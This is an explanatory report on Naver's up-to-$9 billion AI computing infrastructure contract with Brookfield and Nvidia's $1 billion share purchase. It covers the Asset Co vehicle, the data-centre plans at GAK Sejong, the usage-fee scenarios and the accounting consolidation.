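# Naver's deal with Brookfield for up to $9 billion of AI computing infrastructure

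## What did Naver and Brookfield agree in October 2026?

On 27 October 2026 the South Korean internet company Naver announced that it had signed a contract with Brookfield, an investment firm, for up to $9 billion of computing infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI). Brookfield will set up a company, provisionally named Asset Co, to buy AI chips and data-centre capacity. Naver Cloud, Naver's cloud-computing subsidiary, will pay Asset Co a fee to use that equipment and will sell the computing power to customers. Naver guarantees Naver Cloud's payments. Naver said the fee will depend on the revenue of the business, as 박 (2026) reported in *네이버 "브룩필드와 90억 달러 컴퓨팅 인프라 확보 계약 체결*.

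Brookfield's company, Asset Co, will invest at most $9 billion and may spend less. According to 전 (2026), in *최수연이 내세운 ‘2조 AI 수주’...브룩필드는 첫 고객 계약보다 긴 네이버 보증을 받았다*, the equipment will arrive in batches to match customer demand, and Naver assumed the full $9 billion would be spent when it calculated the size of its guarantee. Naver is not borrowing the money, and Brookfield is not using it to buy Naver shares. The US chipmaker Nvidia bought $1 billion of Naver shares under a separate agreement, and some headlines combine the two sums into a $10 billion investment in Naver.

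### The companies

Naver, founded in 1999, runs South Korea's leading search engine and also has shopping, payments and cloud businesses. Its sales in 2025 were 12.04 trillion won, according to a July press release from NVIDIA (2026). *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm* (Lee, 2026) reports that the part of the business that includes advertising and shopping brought in more than half of Naver's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 1.95 trillion won out of 3.47 trillion. At the late October exchange rate, the $9 billion Brookfield deal is worth about as much as Naver's total sales in 2025.

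Naver Cloud sells computing to other businesses and has long run the systems behind Naver's own services, according to a company profile in an AMD press release. Under the October contract, Naver Cloud will operate the new equipment and find the customers.

Brookfield invests in infrastructure, energy, property, private companies and credit for institutions and individuals. It manages more than $1 trillion, about $12 billion of it in South Korea, where it has operated since 2014. 정 (2026) noted in *브룩필드 "韓, AI 선도국 기반 갖춰⋯네이버와 긴밀히 협력* that in November 2025 Brookfield started an AI infrastructure programme of up to $100 billion with Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority.

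The name Brookfield covers more than one company, and reporters do not always distinguish between them. BNN Bloomberg's *Brookfield to commit up to $9 billion* (2026) identifies the investor as Brookfield Asset Management, the arm that manages other people's money. Telecompaper's *Naver seals USD 9 bln Brookfield deal for AI factory expansion* says more specifically that Brookfield's AI Infrastructure Fund is setting up the asset company. Most reporters call Brookfield Canadian and some call it American. Both descriptions have a basis, since the parent, Brookfield Corporation, has its head office in Toronto and Brookfield Asset Management has its head office in New York.

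Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI models run on, will supply the chips for this project. Naver calls the project an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre built to train and run AI models. The project's main site is GAK Sejong, Naver's large data centre in the city of Sejong.

### Chips, megawatts and special purpose vehicles

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed them to draw images on a screen, but they also suit AI training, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Running a finished model to answer requests, called inference, needs the same kind of calculation. Large models need thousands of GPUs working together, and companies that cannot or do not want to buy them can rent them, an arrangement called "GPU as a service". Naver Cloud will use this service as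 Asset Co's customer and also supply it to AI companies.

Operators give the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is a million watts, roughly the draw of 500 electric kettles. A chip count is less informative because GPU generations differ in how much work they do and how much electricity they draw. Power supply and cooling limit what a building can hold. Naver plans to start with 55 MW in the first half of 2027 and reach 200 MW in 2028. Its longer-term aim is one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. A site drawing 200 MW continuously would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

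Asset Co is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up only to own and finance a particular set of assets. Investors use SPVs to keep those assets and any related debts separate from the rest of their business. If the GPUs earn too little, the losses stay with the SPV and with whoever has promised to pay it. Naver Cloud has made such a promise and Naver backs it, so the arrangement protects Brookfield's other holdings better than it protects Naver. Brookfield's side will own all the shares in Asset Co. Naver will still include Asset Co in its accounts as a subsidiary because Naver is considered to control it, according to 김 (2026), in *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약*.

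### From the June plan to the October contract

The project began as a plan between Naver and Nvidia. On 8 June 2026, Korean time, Naver disclosed in a regulatory filing that the two companies had agreed to build AI factories together, and Nvidia also announced the agreement (유, 2026, *네이버, 엔비디아와 'AI 팩토리' 구축···기가와트급 인프라 짓는다*). Nvidia's press release, dated 7 June, describes a first stage of 55 MW at GAK Sejong and a later expansion to gigawatt scale (NVIDIA, 2026). It does not mention Brookfield or name a source of funding for the chips.

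Brookfield's involvement became public on 24 July (25 July in Korea), when the three companies announced a larger first phase of 200 MW during a visit by President Lee Jae Myung to San Francisco. By then Brookfield had signed a nonbinding term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before the contract is written and leaves either side free to walk away. Some accounts at the time made the deal sound more final than it was. In the press release, Naver's founder and chairman, Lee Hae-jin, referred to "our infrastructure supply agreement with Brookfield". The Korea Times' *Naver wins $10 bil. investment from Nvidia, Brookfield* (2026), a report from the Yonhap news agency, described the combined sum as an investment commitment that Naver had already received.

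Nvidia would invest its $1 billion in Naver only after Naver had finalised at least $9 billion of committed financing from elsewhere. Naver therefore needed a binding contract with Brookfield, or with someone else, to get Nvidia's money.

Naver gave more detail in an amended filing on 27 July. 하 and 송 (2026), two analysts at the credit-rating agency Korea Ratings, summarised it the next day in *네이버의 AI Factory 사업 추진계획 및 유상증자 발표*. Brookfield's funding was still a proposal, and Naver had not decided how much of its own money to invest. Naver would negotiate only with Brookfield for 12 weeks from the filing. The analysts wanted to see the final contract before judging the effect on Naver's finances, because a long-term agreement to use someone else's equipment can require fixed payments that strain a company's finances much as debt does.

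On 3 August Naver published an outline of the business structure. Lee (2026), in *NVIDIA Leads the Way in GPUs, Brookfield Invests $9 Billion*, explained for the Korean news site Edaily that Naver could go back to other investors if the talks with Brookfield failed. On 3 September Naver's chairman, Lee Hae-jin, met Bruce Flatt, the head of Brookfield, at Naver's offices south of Seoul. Nam (2026), in *Naver chairman meets Brookfield CEO, discusses AI data center business*, calls Flatt the chief executive of Brookfield Asset Management, while the caption to Naver's own photograph of the meeting calls him chairman of Brookfield Corporation. They discussed the project, and Brookfield said it wanted to stay on for later phases.

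The 12-week exclusive period, counted from the July filing, should have ended on 19 October. Naver announced the signing eight days later. News reports of the signing do not mention an extension, so the companies may have agreed one privately or continued talking without one.

Comparing the summer outline with the October accounts shows some of what changed on the way to the contract:

- In August and September the plan was for Naver to found a new, wholly owned company to run the AI factory. In October the operator was Naver Cloud.
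- In August Naver was considering a minority stake in the SPV. Under the contract Brookfield's side holds 100%.
- Neither Nam nor Edaily's Lee mentioned a guarantee from Naver. In October Naver's board approved one that runs until the end of 2034.

The term sheet may already have provided for the guarantee, and Naver may have left it out of its summer publicity. This can't be checked because the term sheet is not public. Either way, the descriptions from August and September did not mention the guarantee, which is the most important promise Naver makes in the deal.

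Naver said on 27 October that the contract satisfied Nvidia's condition. Nvidia had asked for "at least" $9 billion of committed financing, whereas Brookfield agreed to invest "up to" $9 billion. Most likely, Nvidia wanted the full amount to be available but did not require anyone to spend it. Nvidia evidently had no objection, because it paid ten days later.

That payment came a week after 30 October, the date in the July filing. Korea Ratings had described 30 October as the latest date under the contract and the timetable as open to extension, and that day Naver filed a new date of 6 November (유, 2026, *18조원 지급보증 안은 네이버···AI 팩토리 고객 확보가 성패 가른다*). The delay therefore does not mean that Nvidia missed a deadline. On 6 November Naver confirmed in another filing that Nvidia had paid in full (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입⋯3대 주주로*). Naver planned to list the new shares on the stock exchange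 on 27 November.

On 12 November, Naver announced the first customer, an unnamed US company that specialises in inference. The contract is worth 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) and covers 20 MW, a tenth of the capacity Naver plans for 2028.

### Why the same $9 billion is worth fewer won

Korean reports put the Brookfield investment at about 13.3 trillion won in July and about 11.9 trillion in October. Brookfield's maximum investment is set in dollars and did not change, but the won rose against the dollar between those months.

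The July filings valued Nvidia's $1 billion at 1.4809 trillion won, or about 1,481 won to the dollar. At that rate, $9 billion would be 13.3 trillion won. 박's October figure for the $9 billion is 11.9277 trillion won, or about 1,325 won to the dollar. The October figure is lower because the dollar lost roughly a tenth of its value against the won over those three months.

Nvidia's investment also shrank in won, though Nvidia was still paying $1 billion. On 3 November Naver fixed the amount at about 1.3412 trillion won, some 140 billion won less than the July estimate. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 네이버에 1조3412억원 투자 확정⋯3대 주주로, 지분 4.13% 전망*, attributed the difference to the exchange rate. Won figures for this deal can therefore be compared only if they are from about the same date.

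### Which documents are public

The deal consists of several agreements, including an investment and operating agreement and a separate agreement for the supply of GPU services, according to Naver's guarantee filing. The agreements are not public, so outsiders know about them only from press releases, Naver's regulatory filings and what company officials have told reporters.

Naver's filings deserve the most weight, since a listed company has to disclose major commitments. It made at least three relevant filings on 27 October. In one, an amended "future business and management plan", it reported that the infrastructure contract was complete (변, 2026, *네이버, 브룩필드와 90억달러 AI 인프라 계약…AI 팩토리 본격 추진*). Another set out the guarantee, and a third covered the fee that Naver Cloud will pay its parent for the guarantee. Most of the firm dates and won amounts come from Naver's filings about the Nvidia share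 issue, made from July to November.

The press releases are useful for the companies' plans and the exact status of the deal in July, but the companies wrote them to promote the project, and they contain little about who pays if it goes badly. The filings also have gaps. The guarantee filing appears to contain no statement on whether Naver Cloud would owe Asset Co a minimum fee for periods when the equipment had no paying customers.

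## What is the AI factory, and what will be built?

Naver Cloud described its AI factory to reporters in Seoul on 26 November 2026, according to 최 (2026), in *네이버클라우드, "2030년 AI 팩토리 GW급 확대⋯2027년 55MW 가동*. GPUs, electricity and data go in, and computing capacity for training and inference comes out. The process has five steps:

1. Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and cables carry the power to racks, the tall metal cabinets that hold the servers.
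2. Data arrives over the network. For training, this is a huge collection of text, images or other examples. For inference, it is a request from a user, such as a question or a document to summarise.
3. The GPUs do the calculations. In training, they adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts the examples well. In inference, the model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one.
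4. The customer receives the product. A customer that rents GPUs gets computing time and runs its own software on them. A customer that pays to use a finished model gets tokens.
5. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and the cooling system carries it out of the building.

Naver Cloud mainly plans to sell computing time. It is looking for companies that need a few to tens of megawatts of GPUs, one of its directors said in an interview with 한 (2026), in *[AI 리더스] 네이버클라우드 "아시아 대표 AI 팩토리 기업 도약…글로벌 공략 박차*. The first customer specialises in inference, so it will presumably use the GPUs to produce tokens for its own customers.

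No technical standard separates an AI factory from a data centre with many GPUs, and the name is partly marketing. The director distinguished AI factories from ordinary cloud services by scale. Ordinary cloud services rent out GPUs by the dozen or the hundred, whereas an AI factory runs at least 1,000 at once, and now often thousands or tens of thousands. Naver Cloud has run GPUs since 2016, but its largest cluster so far had about 4,000. Nvidia expects the Naver project to have roughly 100,000 by 2028, though they need not all work as one cluster.

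### How it differs from an ordinary data centre

The biggest physical difference is how much electricity each rack uses. An ordinary rack at Naver draws less than 10 kilowatts (kW), while the racks it is now installing for Nvidia's newest chips draw more than 200 kW, about as much as 100 electric kettles.

All of that power becomes heat, which most data centres remove by blowing cold air through the servers. Naver could still cool Nvidia's B300 chips that way, but air alone is not enough for the next generation, Vera Rubin, according to *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다* (강, 2026). Naver Cloud will therefore make direct liquid cooling standard in the server rooms it builds from 2027. In this method, coolant flows through a metal plate on each GPU and takes heat straight from the chip.

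Liquid cooling also saves space. Naver Cloud's engineers gave the example of a room with 1,008 GPUs, drawing about 3.3 to 4 MW. It needs about 150 square metres of floor with liquid cooling, compared with about 860 with air cooling, which requires aisles for the cold and hot air. Converting an air-cooled room later means rebuilding its power and cooling systems, so the company wants to design new rooms for liquid from the start.

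Naver Cloud has tested liquid cooling at GAK Sejong for about three years, measuring factors such as coolant pressure and flow. It is also preparing for chips too hot for this method. Those might need immersion cooling, in which the whole server sits in a liquid that does not conduct electricity.

The network also matters more, because when thousands of GPUs train one model, each handles part of the work and they must constantly exchange results. A slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Naver Cloud has been studying 400-gigabit network designs with Nvidia. A 400-gigabit link carries 400 times as much data per second as a one-gigabit home broadband line.

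Because the GPUs work in step, their electricity use can also fluctuate sharply. If a whole cluster starts a job at the same moment, its power draw can briefly reach 1.5 to 2 times the equipment's specified level, the director told 한. Naver Cloud therefore measures its GPUs' actual power use and designs the electrical equipment around those measurements.

Heat output rises and falls with power use, and Naver Cloud says its existing automatic controls have trouble adjusting quickly enough. It has developed an AI program that checks the GPU load, temperature and cooling equipment in a server room every minute and recommends changes. A human operator must approve each change because one wrong setting can raise server temperatures by 5 to 10 degrees. Naver Cloud has tested the program in simulations for some rooms at GAK Sejong and aims to start using it in the first quarter of 2027.

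### The Nvidia equipment

The factory will use two generations of Nvidia hardware, Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The B300 is a later, more powerful Blackwell chip. Vera Rubin pairs Nvidia's Rubin GPUs with its Vera central processors, which handle more general computing work.

Nvidia listed both GPU generations for the 200 MW factory in its July press release, but in a blog post about the same announcement it described roughly 100,000 GPUs "built on the NVIDIA Vera Rubin platform". Vera Rubin will probably make up most of the total, because Naver Cloud is already installing it at GAK Sejong and designing its new rooms around it.

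The layout will follow DSX, Nvidia's design for a complete AI factory. DSX covers the chips and servers, the software that runs them, the building, and equipment from other suppliers. The Naver Cloud director said it covers the whole data centre, starting from the power supply. In early November, Naver Cloud and Nvidia were still discussing the design for Vera Rubin, only months before the first stage is due to open.

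Two pieces of DSX software appear in the press releases:

- **MaxLPS** is meant to get as many tokens as possible out of each megawatt. This matters because a site's power supply is limited, so an operator that has used all of it can only produce more by using it better. Nvidia claims that MaxLPS achieves the lowest cost per token.
- **DSX OS** is meant to manage the equipment over its working life, handle faults automatically and let several customers share the factory safely. Nvidia says it helps operators increase their revenue and profit margins.

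These are a supplier's claims about its own product. Neither the June nor the July release contains measurements or comparisons with other designs, and the Naver factory has not opened. Naver Cloud is also still researching sharing between customers as it works to combine Nvidia's design with its own cloud software.

### Stages, chip numbers and cost

Naver plans to expand capacity from 55 MW at opening to 100 MW by the end of 2027, and then to the 200 MW target.

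The date for 1 GW is less firm. In June, *'80조 AI팩토리' 꿈꾸는 네이버···자금 조달은 어떻게?* (유, 2026) gave it as 2030, as did Naver Cloud at its November briefing. Earlier in November, the director had called 1 GW a long-term plan that depends on customer demand, and said Naver first had to prove to customers that it could supply 200 MW reliably.

Brookfield's $9 billion is for the first phase, up to 200 MW. The contract does not fund the other 800 MW of the 1 GW project, though some news reports of the October signing treated it as the start of the whole project. Brookfield has said it wants to stay on for later phases, but that does not commit it to paying for them.

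Choi (2026), in *Big AI ambitions, cautious lenders*, put the cost of the 200 MW expansion at $10 billion. Combining that with Nvidia's figure of 100,000 GPUs gives some rough averages:

- 200 MW ÷ 100,000 GPUs = 2 kW per GPU
- $10 billion ÷ 100,000 GPUs = $100,000 per GPU
- $10 billion ÷ 200 MW = $50 million per MW

The $100,000 covers each GPU and its share of the servers, network, cooling and anything else the $10 billion pays for.

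Applying the same averages to each stage gives the figures below. The dates and capacities are Naver's, and the last two columns are calculations.

| Target date | Total capacity | GPUs, at 2 kW each | Cost, at $50 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | 55 MW | 27,500 | $2.75 billion |
| End of 2027 | 100 MW | 50,000 | $5 billion |
| 2028 | 200 MW | 100,000 | $10 billion |
| 2030, or later | 1,000 MW | 500,000 | $50 billion |

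On these numbers, going from 200 MW to 1 GW would cost another $40 billion, more than four times Brookfield's maximum investment.

The $10 billion figure is imprecise because it adds Nvidia's share purchase to the most that Brookfield might spend. The total could also be higher, because Naver will fund whatever the other two companies do not, according to the July release.

Still, $50 million per MW is close to another published estimate. 유 reported in June that securities firms expected 1 GW to cost up to 80 trillion won, or 80 billion won per MW. That is about $54 million at the July exchange rate and $60 million at the October rate. Because this estimate was for Naver's own plan and was an upper limit, the comparison shows that $10 billion is plausible for this project, but not whether Naver is getting a good price.

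The GPU count is harder to reconcile with what Naver Cloud's engineers have said. Their example room has 1,008 GPUs and 3.3 to 4 MW, or 3.3 to 4 kW per GPU, well above 2 kW. At that rate, 200 MW would power only about 50,000 to 61,000 GPUs, and the cost per GPU would be roughly $165,000 to $200,000.

One possible explanation is that Nvidia counted the two large pieces of silicon in each Rubin GPU as separate GPUs, as it has sometimes done. The 100,000 would then be 50,000 complete units at 4 kW each, which matches the top of the engineers' range. A large share of Blackwell chips, which use less power, would also lower the average. Cost per megawatt is a safer basis for comparison than cost per GPU because it does not depend on how Nvidia counts chips.

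### GAK Sejong today

GAK Sejong, Naver's second data centre, opened in November 2023, ten years after the first, GAK Chuncheon (The Korea Times, *Naver opens new data center in Sejong*, 2023). The site covers 290,000 square metres, and Naver has designed it to hold up to 600,000 servers when complete (Oladimeji, *Naver raises 270m for AI data center project in Sejong*, 2026).

The site can currently draw 135 MW from the grid, and Naver can expand that to 270 MW. Ryu Jun-seok, who leads technology at GAK Sejong, gave both figures in an October talk covered by 최 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026] 류준석 네이버클라우드 기술리더 "GPU 확보 다음은 효율적 운영·확장*. The power comes through a 154-kilovolt substation, according to Data Center Map's directory entry *NAVER Gak Sejong*, which also describes cooling with outside air from the direction of the Geum River. Outside air works for ordinary servers and saves electricity, but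 the Vera Rubin racks will also need the liquid system.

Only part of the data centre has been built so far. Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said on the company's 7 August earnings call that construction had finished on one of GAK Sejong's two sites. Naver was using about a third of the capacity there and working on the rest, according to Lee (2026) in the Edaily report *Naver*.

In November 2025 Naver announced that it would build the second and third phases of its GAK Sejong data centre at the same time, and in April 2026 it secured a loan of 400 billion won (about $270 million) from a public fund for the expansion. The loan is much smaller than the cost of the AI factory because it helps pay for the data centre and doesn't have to cover billions of dollars of GPUs.

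### Where the 200 MW will be

Published accounts differ on whether all 200 MW will be at GAK Sejong. In June, reports placed the first 55 MW there and later capacity abroad. SBS Star's *Naver to Build Gigawatt-Scale AI Factory With Nvidia* described both the 100 MW and 200 MW steps as overseas infrastructure. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Nvidia to Build Gigawatt-Scale AI Factory... Strengthening Sovereign AI* used the word "overseas" only for the 200 MW step.

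In July, Nvidia announced that the companies would build the 200 MW at GAK Sejong. Choi reported the same location in the Korea Herald in October.

Naver's chief executive described a different plan to investors in August. She said Naver would use leased space as much as possible until it reached 200 MW, so that it could enter the market quickly, and that it had already secured most of that space. In the next phase, Naver would build its own data centres, including two more buildings at GAK Sejong, as it expanded towards 1 GW. In November, Naver said its contracted data-centre capacity already exceeded the 200 MW target, Lee reported in the Korea Times.

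The August account is probably closer to the real plan because it is more specific than the press release and fits the power figures better. GAK Sejong's present 135 MW is less than 200 MW, and Naver's search engine and other services already use some of it. If the 135 MW is for the finished site and Naver uses a third of it, about 90 MW is free. That is enough for the first 55 MW, but about 110 MW of the 200 MW would have to come from elsewhere.

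If the supply were expanded to 270 MW, GAK Sejong could hold the whole 200 MW, with 70 MW left for Naver's other services. That 70 MW might also have to power cooling, because data-centre operators sometimes count only the computers when they state capacity. To host the 200 MW there, Naver would have to finish the new buildings and the extra power connection by 2028, earlier than the chief executive's description suggests.

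Most likely, therefore, the first stage will open at GAK Sejong and the later ones will use a mix of GAK Sejong and leased buildings. Naver did not name the leased sites on its August call, so it is unclear whether they are all in South Korea. It also did not say how much power each would have.

One gigawatt is nearly four times GAK Sejong's maximum power supply, so it would not fit there. *네이버-엔비디아, AI 인프라 동맹 확대⋯기가와트급 AI 팩토리 추진* (정, 2026) described the plan in June as at least four times the size of the Sejong data centre. Naver has said that it will need foreign partners to grow beyond 200 MW. In August it said that its talks about data centres in the Middle East were very concrete and that those about South America were at an early stage.

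### Power and construction limits

Naver presents its existing power and land as an advantage over competitors. Its chief executive said in August that Naver already had as much of both as it needed, while companies only now starting construction face shortages of workers, electricity and chips, as well as opposition from local residents, according to Money Today's *Naver, AI investment sees operating profit drop*.

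Ryu was more cautious in October, when he said that electricity was hard to obtain and could become a bottleneck for the data-centre and AI industries. He was talking about South Korea in general and did not report a shortage at GAK Sejong. He also argued for putting more data centres outside the Seoul area, where operators have clustered to be near their users. Sejong is outside that area, about 120 kilometres south of Seoul.

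Floor space is unlikely to be the main limit. At the density the engineers described, the first 55 MW would need 14 to 17 rooms of 1,008 GPUs each, and the full 200 MW would need 50 to 61. The rooms for 200 MW would cover about 7,400 to 9,100 square metres, or roughly 3% of the GAK Sejong site, though the cooling and electrical equipment outside them would need additional space.

Leased buildings may be harder to prepare. If they were designed for air cooling and racks of 10 or 15 kW, their power and cooling systems would need refitting before Vera Rubin racks could go in. A contract for enough megawatts therefore does not guarantee that a building will be ready for the chips on time. The Naver Cloud director said late delivery is already a problem in this business because some companies sign up customers before looking for data-centre space and GPUs.

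## How does the money move, and who owns the equipment?

Asset Co will own the GPUs. Brookfield's AI infrastructure fund will put in money to buy them in batches, or tranches. Asset Co will earn that money back from the usage fee, which Naver Cloud will normally pay from what it collects from customers. What remains after Asset Co pays its costs and any lenders belongs to Brookfield's side, which owns all of Asset Co's shares.

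Naver does not appear to have explained why Naver Cloud replaced the planned new subsidiary as the operator. In August a Naver official had described a smaller role for Naver Cloud, helping the new company find customers and run the business, according to Lee. With this change, any losses from the AI factory will fall on a company that also runs Naver's existing cloud business.

### One tranche from order to last payment

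The contract's prices are not public, but Naver's guarantee filing allows a rough estimate. Naver expects Naver Cloud to owe Asset Co 18.74 trillion won by the end of 2034 if Asset Co spends the full $9 billion. That is about $14.1 billion at the October exchange rate, or $1.57 for every dollar Asset Co spends.

A tranche one-tenth the size of the whole deal would have 20 MW of capacity and $900 million of equipment, and its fees would total about $1.41 billion. Naver Cloud must pay for each tranche over six years, according to 전, so it would pay an average of $236 million a year.

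In early 2027 Naver Cloud signs a customer that wants 20 MW. Asset Co then orders the equipment with Brookfield's money, much of which goes to Nvidia.

In July 2027 the equipment starts operating and the six years begin. The customer pays Naver Cloud, which pays Asset Co its fee and keeps the rest for its own costs and profit. It is not public whether the six years start at delivery, the end of testing or the customer's first use.

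If the customer's contract lasts four or five years, like the first real contract, it ends in 2031 or 2032. Naver Cloud must then renew it or find someone else to use the GPUs, which will be several years old by then. The last fee is due in mid-2033.

Because Asset Co buys the equipment in tranches, Naver can slow down if customers do not appear, an advantage that 유 pointed out. This protects Naver only until Asset Co buys a tranche. After that, somebody has to bear the cost if the equipment stands idle.

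### What "linked to revenue" could mean

Naver says the usage fee is linked to the business's revenue. In August, the plan was for the operator to pay based on how much computing power it used, according to *Naver Unveils Blueprint for AI Factory* (Lee, 2026). Neither description gives a formula for the fee.

The fee formula matters most when sales are poor. Suppose customers of the imaginary tranche pay $300 million a year when all the GPUs are in use. The table shows three possible formulas, each set to produce the same $236 million fee at full use. The $300 million and the formulas are invented for illustration.

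| Customers pay per year | Fee as 79% of revenue | Fee as $150 million plus 29% of revenue | Fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $236 million | $236 million | $236 million |
| $150 million | $118 million | $193 million | $236 million |
| Nothing | Nothing | $150 million | $236 million |

If revenue halves, Naver Cloud keeps $32 million under the first formula, before paying for electricity and staff. It loses $43 million under the second and $86 million under the third. The first two formulas are both "linked to revenue", so Naver's description is not enough to tell who would bear the loss.

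A fee with some minimum seems more likely than a pure share of revenue, though only the contract could confirm this. Brookfield asked for a six-year payment obligation and a guarantee from the parent company, and both would be worth much less if the fee could fall to zero. But Naver has emphasised the link to revenue, which would be misleading if the fee were fully fixed.

### How Asset Co gets its money

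Brookfield's side will own every share in Asset Co, but it may not supply all $9 billion in cash. An SPV like Asset Co can borrow part of the price of its equipment and repay the loan from its future income. If Asset Co borrowed 70% of the cost of the imaginary $900 million tranche, for example, Brookfield's fund would need to provide only $270 million.

The companies have not published the split between shares and loans, the names of any lenders or an interest rate. 김 described Asset Co as fully capitalised by Brookfield, which suggests funding through shares. But the headline of a July article, *엔비디아는 GPU 판매, 브룩필드는 이자 받고…네이버 14조원의 계산* (정, 2026), said Brookfield would receive interest, and the article argued that Naver bore the risk and the burden of repayment. The article appeared three months before the contract, so "interest" may be the reporter's term for a steady fee.

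Lenders to such a company would look closely at its contract with Naver Cloud. *AI Compute Infrastructure* (2026), by the US rating agency KBRA, lists what matters in loans for AI chips, including how durable the income is, how much the hardware will be worth later and whether another company could replace the operator. Asset Co could find it hard to replace the operator, because some of its GPUs will sit in Naver's own building.

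### Electricity, buildings and Naver's own spending

Naver Cloud will probably pay for electricity, since it operates the equipment. 하 and 송 expected Naver to pay for power and floor space, and warned that it would probably have to do so even when GPUs were idle. However, Hur (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Was the Only Buyer of Naver Shares* that Brookfield's money would go into the Sejong expansion, data-centre operations and power supply. Both accounts are from July, before the companies had agreed on the details.

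Electricity is a fairly small part of the total. Running 20 MW all year takes about 175 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 180 won per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about 32 billion won ($24 million), a tenth of the estimated usage fee.

Who pays for the buildings is less clear. 정 (2026) reported in *네이버, 브룩필드와 12조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯엔비디아도 곧 3대 주주로* that Asset Co will acquire data centres as well as GPUs, but Naver already has GAK Sejong and the leased space. Asset Co might pay Naver rent and recover it through the usage fee, or Naver Cloud might pay for the space directly. In the first case, part of the 18.74 trillion won would be rent, and the GPUs would cost less than estimated.

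Naver must also fund whatever its partners do not. NVIDIA gave no figure for this amount in July, and none appears to have been published since.

The one amount on record is the $1 billion that Nvidia paid for its Naver shares. Naver plans to spend all of it on the AI factory business. The July schedule, as summarised by 하 and 송, was:

- 5 billion won in 2026
- 692 billion won in 2027
- 783.8 billion won from 2028 onwards

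These amounts add up to 1.48 trillion won. Naver received about 140 billion won less because of the exchange rate, so it must either have changed the schedule or be planning to cover the difference itself. Naver's own spending on the project is therefore likely to be at least the 1.34 trillion won it received from Nvidia, plus an unknown amount.

### Who has the GPUs after six years?

Asset Co owns the GPUs for as long as Naver Cloud is paying for them. Published accounts of the contract do not cover what happens to them after the payments end. Asset Co could sell them, rent them out again or transfer them to Naver, perhaps at a price already set in the contract.

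The estimated fees would repay the cost of the equipment, with a return, before the six years are over. Anything the old GPUs earn after the six years would be extra profit for whoever has them, but it may not be much, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. 하 and 송 named the GPUs' rapid loss of value as one of the project's main risks.

### Why Asset Co will appear in Naver's accounts

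Companies usually consolidate a subsidiary because they own most of its shares. Naver will own none of Asset Co, but under international accounting rules ownership is not the deciding factor. The relevant standard, IFRS 10, which South Korea has adopted, makes a company consolidate another if it controls it. Control has three parts:

- **Power.** The company can direct the activities that most affect the other company's returns.
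- **Variable returns.** It gains or loses depending on how well the other company does. Losses count, as do benefits other than dividends.
- **A link between the two.** It can use its power to affect its own returns, and is not simply acting as a manager on someone else's behalf.

Voting rights usually decide the first part, but they matter less in an SPV, where contracts may already have settled most of the important decisions. The test then depends on the decisions that remain.

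For Asset Co, those are probably when to buy each tranche, whom to sell the computing power to and at what price, and how to keep the GPUs running. Naver Cloud has a large say in all of them because it finds the customers and operates the equipment. Naver's returns also vary, because Naver Cloud keeps what is left after the fee and Naver pays if Naver Cloud cannot.

There are also arguments that Naver does not control Asset Co. Brookfield's side owns the shares and would normally receive the profits. According to Telecompaper, Asset Co will develop and manage the infrastructure. Edaily reported in September that Brookfield's Bruce Flatt had promised help with buying equipment and attracting customers. Naver has said it concluded that it controls Asset Co, but news reports of the filing do not give its reasoning.

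The conclusion is also weak evidence that there is a minimum usage fee. A minimum would put more of the gains and losses on Naver, which makes it easier to argue that Naver is in control. The evidence is weak because Naver could meet the test for control without bearing most of the losses.

### What consolidation does to the figures

Naver will add all of Asset Co's equipment and debts to its own in the group accounts. If Asset Co spends the full amount, the group's assets will rise by about 11.9 trillion won before depreciation. For comparison, Naver's equity (its assets minus its debts) is about 29 trillion won, based on Kim's figures for the guarantee.

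The effect on liabilities depends on how Brookfield provides the money. Loans count as liabilities, and so do shares that Asset Co must buy back. Other shares held by anyone but the parent count as equity and appear on a separate line called non-controlling interests.

| How Asset Co raises 11.9 trillion won | Added to group liabilities | Added to group equity, as Brookfield's part |
|---|---|---|
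| Only shares, with no duty to buy them back | Nothing | 11.9 trillion won |
| 30% shares and 70% loans | 8.3 trillion won | 3.6 trillion won |
| Only loans, or shares it must buy back | 11.9 trillion won | Nothing |

Asset Co would still be the borrower even if its loan were added to the group accounts, so Naver would not become legally responsible for repaying it. Naver's legal exposure comes from the guarantee of Naver Cloud's payments.

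Consolidation also changes reported profit. The usage fee disappears from the group accounts because one company in the group is paying another. Naver instead records depreciation, the yearly loss in value of the equipment. If all the equipment lost its value evenly over six years, depreciation would be about 2 trillion won a year. Naver's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 451.3 billion won, or 1.8 trillion at an annual rate. The AI factory will bring in new revenue, but the depreciation will be large compared with Naver's current profit.

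Total depreciation would be 11.9 trillion won, while the expected fees are 18.74 trillion. Much of the 6.8 trillion won difference is probably Brookfield's return. It would appear as interest or as Brookfield's share of the profit, which are both deducted after operating profit. The AI factory could therefore report a healthy operating profit and still leave little for Naver's shareholders, so the profit that belongs to those shareholders will be a better measure than operating profit.

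### Is the deal "asset-light"?

In August, before the contract, *Naver taps Brookfield for up to US$9 billion in data center financing* (Wang, 2026) reported that Naver was considering an "asset-light" structure, in which a company operates without owning much equipment. The term is accurate as a description of legal ownership, and Naver does not need $9 billion upfront.

It does not describe the group accounts, which will show the equipment as if Naver owned it. This was still undecided in August, when Lee said the accounting would depend on the final terms, who controlled the assets and the operator's obligations.

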